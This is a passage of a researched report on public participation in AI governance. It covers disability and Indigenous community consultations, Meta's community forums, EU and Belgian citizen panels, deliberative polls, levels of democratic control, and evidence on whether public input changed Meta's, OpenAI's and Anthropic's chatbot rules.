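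The workshops recruited through a disability employee network, so they probably reached few people outside paid work. The researchers helped judge the models' answers, and none of the team was Deaf or hard of hearing. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 16 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for Llama. The judges did not know which model had written an answer, which makes bias in Microsoft's favour less likely in the judging. Kim and colleagues accept that working for a developer may have led them to focus on harms that a company can fix.

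In Hawai'i, public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers now use chatbots to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 teachers and other educators on O'ahu to design tools for checking the results. In ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, for example, his visit ended "tragically" with his death. The account left out that he had tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

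Participants wanted tools that would identify sources, show whether an answer took a Western or a Native Hawaiian view, and flag problems. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of a piece of knowledge, which is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, and an ordinary citation would not be enough for that. A developer could easily have built a source checker without realising this. The workshops produced designs but no measured improvements, and Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific designs may not suit other places.

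### What it costs a community to take part

Consultation takes time from people who may have little to spare. Bergman and colleagues paid $75 an hour for a two-hour commitment. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour for work spread over a year, and 8 of their 23 participants left early because their schedules or jobs changed. Kim and colleagues do not mention paying the people in their workshops. Because the work can also be distressing, they limited judging sessions to 90 minutes and let judges skip categories that upset them, and Bergman and colleagues toned down the most toxic examples.

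Small communities can also expect more requests per person. If ten developers each consulted 100 speakers of a language with 2,000 speakers, and nobody took part twice, they would need half of all the speakers. Published tests can reduce this burden, and Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts for other developers. But such tests need updating, because accepted terms change over time and differ between languages. "Handicapped", for instance, is an official term in French but offensive in English.

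*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns that once a project has damaged a community's trust, later projects may fail for lack of support. It also criticises researchers who neither cite Indigenous experts nor include them as authors because the experts' ways of working fall outside academic norms. The study in Hawai'i avoided some of these problems. Members of the team had worked with the schools for years, and two of the nine authors came from Ulu Lāhui, a Honolulu foundation.

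Communities may also lose control of what they share. Stories and recordings that people provide to improve a model can end up in a commercial product that doesn't benefit them. Many Indigenous groups therefore insist on data sovereignty, the principle that a community owns its data and decides how others use it. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites Peter-Lucas Jones, head of the Māori language organisation Te Hiku Media, as saying that Indigenous communities must govern their own digital data. Even publishing material for free can go against a community's wishes if the community has not consented.

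*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that communities define correct behaviour before anyone builds a dataset, and keep the right to withdraw their recordings and control later uses. It adds that a community may want a system not to recognise or record some speech, for example, for cultural or privacy reasons. The right to withdraw is hard to honour once a model has been trained on the recordings, because deleting a recording does not remove what the model learned from it. One way to address this is to keep sensitive material in a separate store that the model retrieves from only when it answers, so its owners can remove it.

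### Do local methods work for a general model?

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that local methods do not transfer easily to foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks. It rates existing efforts, including Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's grants, on a scale from consultation to ownership. Most were near the consultation end, with participants able to comment on a model's behaviour but not to decide whether to build it, what data to use or where to deploy it.

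They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two main reasons for it. First, companies have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders, they often are not liable for what others do with their models, and a community partner might criticise them in public. Second, people know most about their own circumstances, but a general model is supposed to work everywhere. This problem would remain even if a government or a university built the model. A teacher can judge the risks of a particular tutoring program in her classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" in every conversation a model might have.

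WeBuildAI supports this argument. Its participants could build the algorithm because the algorithm made one repeated decision, used eight factors and affected groups that the researchers could name. Lee and colleagues say that systems with hundreds of factors would need further research. A general chatbot has no fixed list of factors, and nobody could list all the groups it affects, let alone agree on each group's share of the vote.

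Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers above the general model. Non-profits, unions or local governments would run a "subfloor" of shared data, tests and rules for one field. A "surface" would be a single tool in a particular place. In their medical example, patient organisations collect speech in various dialects and accents to improve software that transcribes appointments, and identify risks it should be tested for. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the software. The clinics do not have to repeat the shared work, and communities do not all have to compete for one developer's attention.

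The plan is largely untested, as all three worked examples are hypothetical. A tool would inherit the general model's faults, and it is unclear who would be responsible when it caused harm. A large subfloor could also become as remote from its members as the companies are. The proposal helps least when people use a general chatbot directly. For example, when a blind person asks one how to cook an egg, no clinic or union checks the answer.

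For such users, the general model has to improve, and the ceiling may be less of an obstacle to this than Suresh and colleagues suggest. Disabled people's tests work on any model, and a developer could correct the advice about the hot pan without making the chatbot worse for anyone else. Knowledge of this kind seems to carry over well to a general model, but communities' power to decide does not, because their preferences can conflict and the developer chooses which to follow. It is also harder for a community to refuse a general model. Teachers in Hawai'i can keep a chatbot out of their lessons, but they cannot stop it from giving other people its version of Captain Cook's death.

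## Who decides what the public is asked?

The organiser usually decides what the public is asked, and that choice can determine part of the result before anyone votes. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum could reject any of the 38 proposals but could not add their own. Governments keep similar control when they consult people about AI, so public sponsorship alone doesn't solve the problem.

### What Meta left off the agenda

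According to Meta's list of its forums, the guiding question in 2023 was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" This wording presupposes that there will be a chatbot and that people will use it. The proposals therefore covered how a chatbot should behave, not whether a company should release one or how it should earn money from it. The closest they came to the subject of money was whether a chatbot may use people's online activity, the kind of data Meta's advertising depends on, to personalise its answers.

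Meta has published three criteria for choosing a topic. The topic should be significant, meaning it may matter for society and technology. It should be difficult, with clear dilemmas, hard trade-offs or a wide range of likely opinions. It should also be broad, with several possible solutions that would affect a whole category of governance and not just one product.

Advertising inside chatbot conversations seems to meet all three criteria. The public would have to weigh free access against the risk that a trusted assistant steers people towards a purchase, and one rule could cover every chatbot a company runs. The criteria therefore don't explain why the forum left advertising out. Teams from Meta and Stanford chose among the topics that qualified.

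A missing option can change what a result appears to mean. In this invented example, 100 people rank three policies on companion chatbots:

| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion chatbots | Allow them with a notice | Allow them without a notice | 55 |
| Allow them with a notice | No companion chatbots | Allow them without a notice | 35 |
| Allow them without a notice | Allow them with a notice | No companion chatbots | 10 |

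If the survey asks only whether companion chatbots should come with a notice, 90 people say yes and 10 say no. If it also offers a ban, 55 prefer the ban and 45 prefer chatbots with a notice. Both results are accurate, but a company that asked only the first question could announce that nine in ten people want a notice, and many readers would take this as approval of companion chatbots.

Meta's agenda was less restrictive than that. Participants could say that chatbots should not be human-like at all, or that they should not engage in romance. They could favor limits a company might dislike, as long as they accepted that the product would exist.

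The choice of countries also matters. In 2023, Brazilian participants started out much more positive about AI than Americans, so swapping one country for another could have changed the combined figures considerably without changing anyone's mind. Nothing suggests that Meta picked countries to influence the results, and in 2024 it deliberately turned to the Global South, but people in countries it did not choose had no say.

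### The charge of participation-washing

Critics worried about this kind of exercise before any of the AI forums took place. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the charge of participation-washing from fields such as international development, where powerful agencies had manufactured the consent of local communities and then claimed to have it.

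"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes labour people may not know they are doing, such as labelling pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Participation as consultation brings different groups into a short project. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both the designers and the community. Suresh and colleagues see a similar gradation in Arnstein's ladder.

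Meta's forums are consultation by this definition. Sloane and colleagues warn that consultation can become a performance. For instance, when cities require a workshop before granting a building permit, the experts may hold the workshop and ignore what people say. They also argue that companies tend to pay for consultation early in a product's life, then expect the product to spread without further cost, so it ends up in places where nobody was consulted. This second concern applies more to a chatbot with users in many countries than to a building, which stays in one place.

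Publishing the results is a good safeguard against a sponsor quietly discarding what it hears. Stanford released the full tables from 2023, so anyone can compare what participants wanted with what Meta later did or said. Without those tables, readers could not see that Meta's summary left out the limit on romance. Publication doesn't help with questions that nobody asked, because they have no results to publish.

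Sloane and colleagues wrote a short argument based on examples from outside AI forums. They explain how consultation can go wrong, but they don't indicate how often it does.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses historical examples to show that participation can serve the people who organize it. British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and cited those chiefs as evidence that British rule was legitimate. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in designing office technology. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, and the method could succeed without benefiting the workers. A French poster from 1968 makes the same complaint by conjugating "to participate" from "I" to the plural "you" and then switching to "they profit".

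Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and the seventh was an intern there, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry. Birhane and colleagues still think participation can give communities new skills and more control over their lives, though they caution that these benefits are gradual and hard to measure. A consultation could therefore be genuine even if it has no visible result.

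They hold that activities convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics". In a democracy, citizens have rights and decision-makers answer to the public, but a forum participant whose view Meta ignores has nobody to appeal to.

Meta announced in 2022 that recommendations would not bind it, and it has never claimed otherwise. It also says that working with academics, civil society groups, government policymakers and specialists in deliberation helps reduce bias. These advisers can catch slanted briefing materials, and a committee vetted the materials in 2023. They are probably less able to add topics to the agenda, because advisers who review the arguments for and against 38 proposals are working from an existing list.

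### How much control did other companies keep?

Meta is one of several companies that have commissioned such work. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), written for the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, reviews projects from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It examines the purpose of each project, the design of its deliberation and its results, and considers the projects against the wider aims of deliberative democracy.

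Companies shared control of the agenda to very different degrees. Participants in Anthropic's experiment wrote most of the statements they voted on, although the organisers decided which to remove. OpenAI chose the prompts for its 2025 survey but let people write their own criteria for a good answer. Its earlier grants went further by letting ten outside teams design their own processes. Participants in Meta's forum could only rate what others had written and ask experts questions.

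Because Meta's organisers used a closed list of proposals, they could prepare arguments for and against each one and ask participants the same questions before and after deliberation. Anthropic's participants could add their own proposals but heard no counter-arguments. An organiser could combine the two approaches by having one group write proposals, preparing materials on the most popular ones, and convening a second group to deliberate on them. This would take longer and cost more.

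Another defence of narrow questions is that a company can act on the answers. If participants had voted against chatbots altogether, Meta would almost certainly have ignored them, and critics would have had a better case for calling the forum a performance. Meta says its metaverse forum played a direct role in adding a tool that mutes abusive speech, which is the sort of change a specific question can produce.

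This defence is more convincing on the question of release than on the question of money. A company can ban advertising in conversations about as easily as it can remind users that they are talking to a machine, but the ban would cost it revenue. "What we can act on" can easily come to mean "what we are willing to act on", and outsiders cannot tell which of the two shaped an agenda. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own wish for broad topics.

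*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to the companies. Aviv Ovadya runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, and two of his co-authors work at Meta's AI research lab. The paper calls Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment imperfect first steps in a promising direction, and says they help organisations learn how to run such a process. It argues that participants have too little power, since Meta's forums only inform the company's decisions.

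### Did two government panels do any better?

Company sponsorship may not be the main reason the public is asked narrow questions. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two publicly funded panels and concluded that they built support for policies already in place. They define "citizenwashing" as creating the illusion that citizens have shaped a decision when their input has no real chance of affecting it.

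The European Commission convened the first of these panels in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that companies were then promoting as the metaverse. Over three weekends, it asked 150 people from across the EU what vision, principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds. Like Meta that year, the Commission took the technology for granted and asked how to improve it.

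Petit and Oleart describe several ways in which the organisers influenced the discussion:

- Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panel, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.
- The briefing document's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online.
- The experts were mostly Commission staff, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. A Renault director spoke, and the organisers showed a promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse" without a critical view alongside it.
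- Participants' early questions went unanswered until the end of the first weekend, when experts replied alongside an improvised comedy act. During the last weekend, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

The panel produced 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. In July 2023 the Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds, which drew on the recommendations mainly where they supported the Commission's arguments.

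Belgium's foreign ministry held the other panel from February to April 2024, when the country was chairing meetings of EU governments. Sixty Belgians met for three weekends to discuss AI. EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the union's main AI law, two months before the panel began. Participants were to offer broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations. The organisers said the participants' work was a message to society as well as to politicians.

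This panel gave participants no introductory briefing. They saw 15 demonstrations of AI and received a list of books, films and television series, including a book by Microsoft's president. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none came from trade unions or the digital rights groups that were criticising the AI Act at the time. When one participant asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator cut in and moved on. An expert later addressed the point briefly.

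According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers were concerned before the final weekend that participants had become very critical of AI, so they changed the choice of experts to restore what they saw as balance. The participants mentioned concerns about risk 14 times in their final texts, but their visions focused on making the EU a leader in AI, with more private investment and low taxes.

### How strong is the evidence from the two panels?

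Petit and Oleart have good evidence of what the organisers did. Both attended every session, compared notes with other observers, spoke to organisers and participants, and catalogued the experts by employer. They could follow only the French-speaking working groups in Belgium, but heard similar arguments in the plenary sessions. Others can also check the wording of the questions and the imbalance among experts.

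Petit and Oleart have weaker evidence that this control changed the outcome. No comparison panel considered a broader question or heard from different experts, so the participants might have favoured investment anyway. They report no survey of opinions from before the panels, whereas Meta's forum, despite its limits, shows what participants thought before the briefing. They also did not measure whether the panels increased support for EU policy among the public or officials. "Building support" is their interpretation of the panels' purpose.

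A milder reading is also possible. Nearly three-quarters of the European panel's recommendations concerned topics other than industry and jobs. Participants may have left out binding laws because they were advising an institution that would choose the legal instrument itself.

They argue that the results served big technology companies because these companies lobbied heavily on EU policy, the policy reflects the companies' interests, and the panels' results resemble the policy. Yet both panels stressed European competitiveness and independence, partly in response to American companies such as Meta. A plan to build up European rivals doesn't obviously serve Meta or Google, though more public money for the industry might.

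Petit and Oleart are critics of the whole panel format, which they think cuts citizens off from parties, unions and campaign groups. They acknowledge a degree of subjectivity, and they accept that some narrowing of a topic is unavoidable and that agreement between a panel and existing policy is not a problem in itself. Their case is strongest on how much discretion organisers have, and the change of experts in Belgium is direct evidence that organisers sometimes use it to steer a discussion.

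Their preferred remedy, giving organised groups a larger role, does address agenda control. A trade union can raise working conditions without waiting for a consultation's organiser to put them on the agenda. But such groups have their own agendas, and companies are often the best at organised lobbying. The Commission, meanwhile, continues to invest in the format, and committed more than €25 million to nine research projects on deliberative democracy between 2023 and 2025.

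### Using a law as the agenda

An organiser can also take the questions from a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll held in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law. By then, the federal government had passed little legislation on AI, and most states had introduced their own bills. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

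Colorado's law deals with predictive systems that help make decisions about people, not with chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use such systems. A company has little reason to raise legal responsibility in its own forum.

When the agenda comes from a law, participants still judge proposals that someone else wrote. But voters can remove the legislators who wrote them, and the proposals impose duties on companies rather than offer a choice of product features. Stanford's lab also runs Meta's forums, so the same method can serve quite different agendas.

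The Colorado sample was small, with 52 participants and 67 controls. If opinion were about evenly split, final support in the two groups would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The national sample can reveal smaller differences, but it includes people outside Colorado, who don't live under the law.

Taiwan's 2024 deliberation concerned information integrity, which broadly means keeping false or deceptive material from misleading people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists it as a poll on "Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity". This title presents AI as part of the remedy, much as the European panel's question presented virtual worlds as something to develop, though a title is slim evidence of what participants could say. The list does not record what became of the participants'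 proposals, so it can't show whether the poll influenced policy more than the European panels did.

The table compares who controlled the agenda in each of the main cases.

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who wrote what participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | The organisers |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Mostly participants, after moderation |
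| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | A language model, with some criteria from participants |
| European panel, 2023 | European Commission | Participants |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | Participants |
| US national deliberation, 2025 | Stanford | Colorado's legislators |

Participants in the two government panels wrote their own proposals, which gave them more freedom than people had in Meta's forum, but they had less information and someone else still set the question. Public sponsorship thus seems to help with only part of the problem, leaving the choice of question and information to the organiser's good faith.

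### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale of how much decision-making power an organisation has given up. They borrowed the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a person has handed to the machine. They illustrate the scale with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | How decisions are made | Example: rules on persuasion |
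|---|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation decides alone | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | A public process informs the decision | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which applies by default | Participants' rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The decision is binding if it is feasible | The company has no veto |
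| L4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions | A process begins whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | Participants control the system for revising the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums on AI at L1 because they inform the company's policies and products without deciding anything. The 2023 forum fits this level because Meta chose its timing and subject, and someone at Meta had to interpret the survey results before they could become a rule. An L2 process has to produce something the company can apply directly.

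The same event would have moved up a level, to L2, if Meta had promised in advance to adopt any proposal that won at least 60 per cent support in all four countries, unless it published a reason from a list agreed beforehand. The limit to friendly companionship would have passed with 73 to 78 per cent support. So would the use of past conversations if users know about it and can delete them, with 78 to 88 per cent. Human-like chatbots with disclosure would have failed, because support was only 58 per cent in Germany and 52 per cent in the United States.

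Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding rulings on decisions about individual posts, and Ovadya and colleagues rate these rulings L4. The board's advice on wider policy isn't binding and counts as L1. Its members don't represent the public, whereas the Community Forum has a claim to, so Meta has not combined binding power and representativeness in one body.

Giving the public more power is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues list 13 qualities to check first, including how representative and informed participants are, whether outsiders can verify the process, and whether anyone holds the organisation to its promises. A binding vote by poorly informed people could commit a company to a bad rule. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum still had gaps in their technical knowledge afterwards, which is a good reason for caution about binding votes on technical matters, though less so on romance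 or privacy.

The levels only partly measure agenda control. Up to L3, the organisation can choose the question, so a company that held a binding vote on the colour of its chatbot's logo could rank above one that took advice from a forum on child safety. L4 limits that choice by fixing in advance when a process must begin and what it covers. Participants gain real control over when and how to use the process only at L5, and only within the area the organisation has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask people to state the scope of each process as well as its level.

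They also suggest that the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when those outsiders can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Their examples include how safe a model must be before release and major changes to a chatbot that many people depend on emotionally. So release decisions, which Meta's agenda left out, are among the first they would consider.

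This puts Ovadya and colleagues at odds with Birhane and colleagues, who want democratic institutions to settle matters of great public concern. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial, but argue that companies understand their systems better and can move faster, that governments aren't always democratic, and that AI crosses borders. They also claim that sharing power would cost a company much less than forced compliance with regulation or a loss of public trust, though they give no figures. The two positions are compatible on many everyday questions, because a law can set limits and a company can consult people on what its chatbot does within them. They conflict when no law exists, because a company that runs a respectable consultation may have an argument against passing one.

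### Plans for a global assembly

People affected by AI live in every country, and no government or company can claim to speak for them all. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five ways to consult them, based on interviews and workshops in mid-2024:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly meets to discuss AI
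- organisers hold a series of separate dialogues around the world
- a large number of people contribute through an online system
- deliberations on other subjects take up questions about AI.

These options differ in who would control the agenda. Citizens who review a summit have to respond to what governments chose to discuss. An independent assembly could set its own questions, but no government or company would have asked for the answers, and nobody might feel obliged to reply. Davies treats agenda-setting as an open design problem, along with recruitment and combining results from different countries.

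In February 2025, Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a larger project, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance, at the AI summit in Paris. It aims to bring more than 10,000 people from around the world into deliberations on how to govern AI. Both organisers have long experience, but Missions Publiques helped to run the European and Belgian panels and the Stanford lab runs Meta's forums, so the coalition will face the same questions about who sets its agenda and who pays.

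A Global Citizens Assembly is also planned for 2026. Malkin and Goni's *What Comes First, Global Democracy or its Technologies?* examines Assemblis, a platform built to help communities take part in it. They question whether there is yet a global public, or enough citizen-run infrastructure, to sustain assemblies on this scale. They don't describe AI as the assembly's subject, so an assembly devoted to AI still looks like a proposal. The 2026 event could still cover AI among other topics, as in the last of Davies's options.

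## Has public input changed how AI systems are designed?

Public input has changed a few written rules and perhaps some product features. In the two clearest cases, Anthropic added a principle on disability for its Claude 3 models, and OpenAI rewrote a sentence on political content in its Model Spec. Meta says its forums have had much broader influence but gives outsiders little evidence they can check. In 2025, its chatbot rules allowed romantic role-play, which most participants in its 2023 forum had opposed.

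### What would count as evidence?

Suppose that 70 per cent of a forum's participants want a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine. Four kinds of evidence could then show that they influenced the company, each harder to get than the one before:

1. The company states that the finding "informed" its approach.
2. It publishes a new rule on reminders and links the rule to the finding.
3. Testers find that the chatbot now gives reminders in 90 per cent of long conversations, up from 20 per cent.
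4. Something shows that the company would not have made the change anyway, such as a plan from before the forum with no reminders in it.

The first kind is weak because a company that has paid for a forum has a reason to call it useful whatever happened afterwards. Say a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a forum affected a decision. If companies say "informed" in 90 per cent of the cases where the input mattered and in 80 per cent of those where it didn't, the statement should raise that estimate only to about 33 per cent:

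**(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33**

A company's statement that public input changed its AI system is weak evidence if the company would say so either way. Showing the wording before and after the change, and linking the difference to a particular finding from the consultation, is stronger evidence because it is harder to do if the input made no difference. For example, if companies did this in 50 per cent of cases where input mattered and 10 per cent of cases where it didn't, a reader who began with a 30 per cent estimate that input mattered should raise it to about 68 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration.

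The fourth kind is rare because companies usually have plans before they ask anyone. OpenAI says its staff weighed the proposals from its 2025 survey alongside changes to products and behaviour that were already under way. A company could remove much of the doubt by giving its plans to an outside body before a consultation and publishing them afterwards. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have done this.

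This standard can be unfair to companies, because the public sees no change when participants' objections persuade a company to drop a feature before launch.

### What Meta says its forums changed

Meta's most specific claim is that its 2022 forum on bullying and harassment "played a direct role" in adding mute assist to Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. The tool automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Outsiders can confirm that Meta offers it, but not which of the forum's 56 proposals led to it, how much of it Meta had built before participants met, or whether it reduced harassment. Meta offers it to creators of virtual worlds as one of several tools, which is a smaller step than imposing it everywhere.

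Meta makes broader claims about its 2023 forum on chatbots. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, the company says the results helped shape some of its "most foundational choices" in designing generative AI products. The table lists Meta's examples beside the closest results from the forum.

| What Meta says the forum influenced | Closest result after deliberation | What Meta leaves out |
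|---|---|---|
| Notices and other disclosure features | No more than 5 per cent in any country thought a notice unnecessary | Which notices it added or changed |
| Its strategy on chatbot memory | 74 to 84 per cent accepted the use of past conversations if users know | What the strategy was before |
| A more neutral default for AI agents | 66 to 73 per cent wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default | The product, the date and the earlier default |
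| Attention to vulnerable users in its product strategy | Meta cites no figure | Any particular decision |

Meta says the forum helped a team of design and product experts choose the neutral default. But most participants already wanted an inoffensive default before the discussions, so the team would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. Meta also depends on advertisers, so it has its own reasons to avoid a chatbot that offends people.

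The claim about memory is easier to compare with products. Meta added memory to its assistant in January 2025 and let users delete what it remembers, which is close to what participants wanted. But OpenAI had already given ChatGPT memory with similar controls in February 2024, so Meta might well have built the same controls to keep up, even without the forum.

Meta adds that it designed the forum to give direction on basic values, so it can return to the findings for later decisions. Reusing the findings is sensible, because the forum was expensive and people's views on secrecy and consent may outlast any one product. But it also makes the claim that the forum influenced Meta's decisions almost impossible to refute, since Meta could connect nearly any future notice or privacy setting with what people said in October 2023.

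### Did the 2024 and 2025 forums change anything?

Meta promises to publish updates on what each forum changes. Between March and June 2026, it added the wearables forum to its public list of forums, but the only product change on the list in both months was mute assist. Meta named no change from the October 2024 forum on agents, which was 20 months old by June, or from the two November 2025 forums.

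Seven months is a short time to redesign a pair of glasses, so the lack of claims about the wearables forum's influence is weak evidence that it had none. The 2024 forum is a better test because its participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, and Meta could change a software setting quickly. In its defence, Meta says that its forums often deal with long-term questions and that the results may affect several decisions over time.

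Timing would complicate any claim by Meta or its partners that the forums influenced the design of AI agents. Participants in the industry-wide forum of November 2025 wanted agents to get approval before finalising important actions, but OpenAI, which did not help run the forum, had published a similar rule two months earlier. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the user and the agent first agree on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent confirms the flights, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000 before it books anything.

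OpenAI had also warned in its Model Spec that users may get into the habit of approving everything if an agent asks them to confirm trivial actions, a problem that the forum's published findings leave open. A company that adopts the forum's advice in 2027 would therefore be following a practice that a competitor had already described in more detail.

### Romantic chatbots as a test case

A company's later conduct, compared with a clear finding from a public consultation, is better evidence of whether the public influenced its designs than the company's own account. By the end of the 2023 forum, 73 to 78 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship and avoid romance. Meta, which sponsored the forum and had the results, offers chatbot characters with which people can hold personal conversations.

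In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document that set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

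Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported that Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots engage in romantic role-play with adults.

Meta's later rules dealt with teenagers. At the end of August, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers and limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October, it announced controls to let parents turn off their children's private chats with the characters. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version.

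Meta's rule for adults is the part of this record most relevant to the forum. Participants supported a limit on romance in general, and 22 months later Meta still permitted romantic role-play. None of the forum's proposals concerned minors, so it produced no figure on children. Participants who opposed romance with chatbots for users in general would presumably have objected even more strongly to it for children.

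Meta did not break a promise to participants, because the forum's results were not binding, and a company may have good reasons to depart from a majority view. The forum's results were also mixed, since most Brazilian participants would let people use chatbots in any legal way they like.

The document set out what chatbot behavior Meta's staff should accept, so it cannot show how often chatbots behaved that way. It is also not known whether the people who wrote it had seen the forum's results. Either the results did not reach the staff writing rules on the same subject, or those staff saw them and chose a different policy, for which Meta has not published a reason.

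The order of events suggests that press coverage and the political reaction that followed caused the changes for teenagers. In its account of the 2023 forum, Meta does not mention romance or the new rules for teenagers, but it does say that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. Such statements establish little, because a company can make them truthfully even when an internal document allows its chatbots to flirt with children.

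### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI published its survey results on 27 August 2025 and revised the Model Spec 16 days later. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits its "Collective Alignment process" with several improvements to the parts of the Model Spec on safety limits and truthfulness. The same revision added rules for agents, changed the order of authority among instructions and introduced a new way of refusing unsafe requests. OpenAI does not attribute any of these larger changes to the survey.

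The best-documented edit concerns political content. OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI services, summarizes the study in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and gives the wording before and after the edit. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content on any topic if it is written for a broad or unspecified audience and meets the same condition. A second summary, by LLMBase, describes the same change.

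Suppose a user asks for a speech attacking a named senator's record on housing, to be read at a public rally. Under the old wording, a model might have refused because a speech about one politician did not seem "general". The new wording makes clear that it should help. Both wordings rule out a version that plays on the fears of recently widowed pensioners in one town.

OpenAI calls this kind of edit a clarification, meaning that participants wanted something the Model Spec's principles already supported but its wording left in doubt. It separates clarifications from changes of principle, where participants disagreed with the document itself. The two best-known proposals that it did not adopt would have required more than new wording:

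| What many participants wanted | Decision in 2025 | OpenAI's reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule | No later revision lists a change to it |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale | The ban on targeted manipulation remained |
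| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards | OpenAI announced a launch for December 2025, then postponed it |

According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI already intended to allow erotica for adults before it surveyed the public. If the company eventually releases this feature, that will not be good evidence that the survey caused the decision. The survey may have had the smaller effect of reassuring OpenAI that many people agreed with its plan.

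The proposal on tailored political content conflicted with one of the highest-ranking commitments in the Model Spec, whose "red-line principles" rule out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's reason here is also good, because a single tailored leaflet may do little harm, but a campaign could ask for a million of them.

OpenAI's account is more credible than Meta's because OpenAI published the proposals it rejected as well as the edits it made. When a company lists only the proposals it accepted, readers can't tell what share of the total they were. OpenAI also acknowledges that it would have to go back to participants to find out whether its edits reflected what they meant.

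### Have the OpenAI changes lasted?

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least four times since the September 2025 edits. In October 2025 it extended the guidance on mental health, and in December it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it clarified the rules on relationships between models and teenagers. The largest rewrite came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

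OpenAI does not mention a change to the rule on political content in any of its summaries of these revisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red-line principles unchanged. The rule has therefore probably survived, though OpenAI may have reworded it along with much else.

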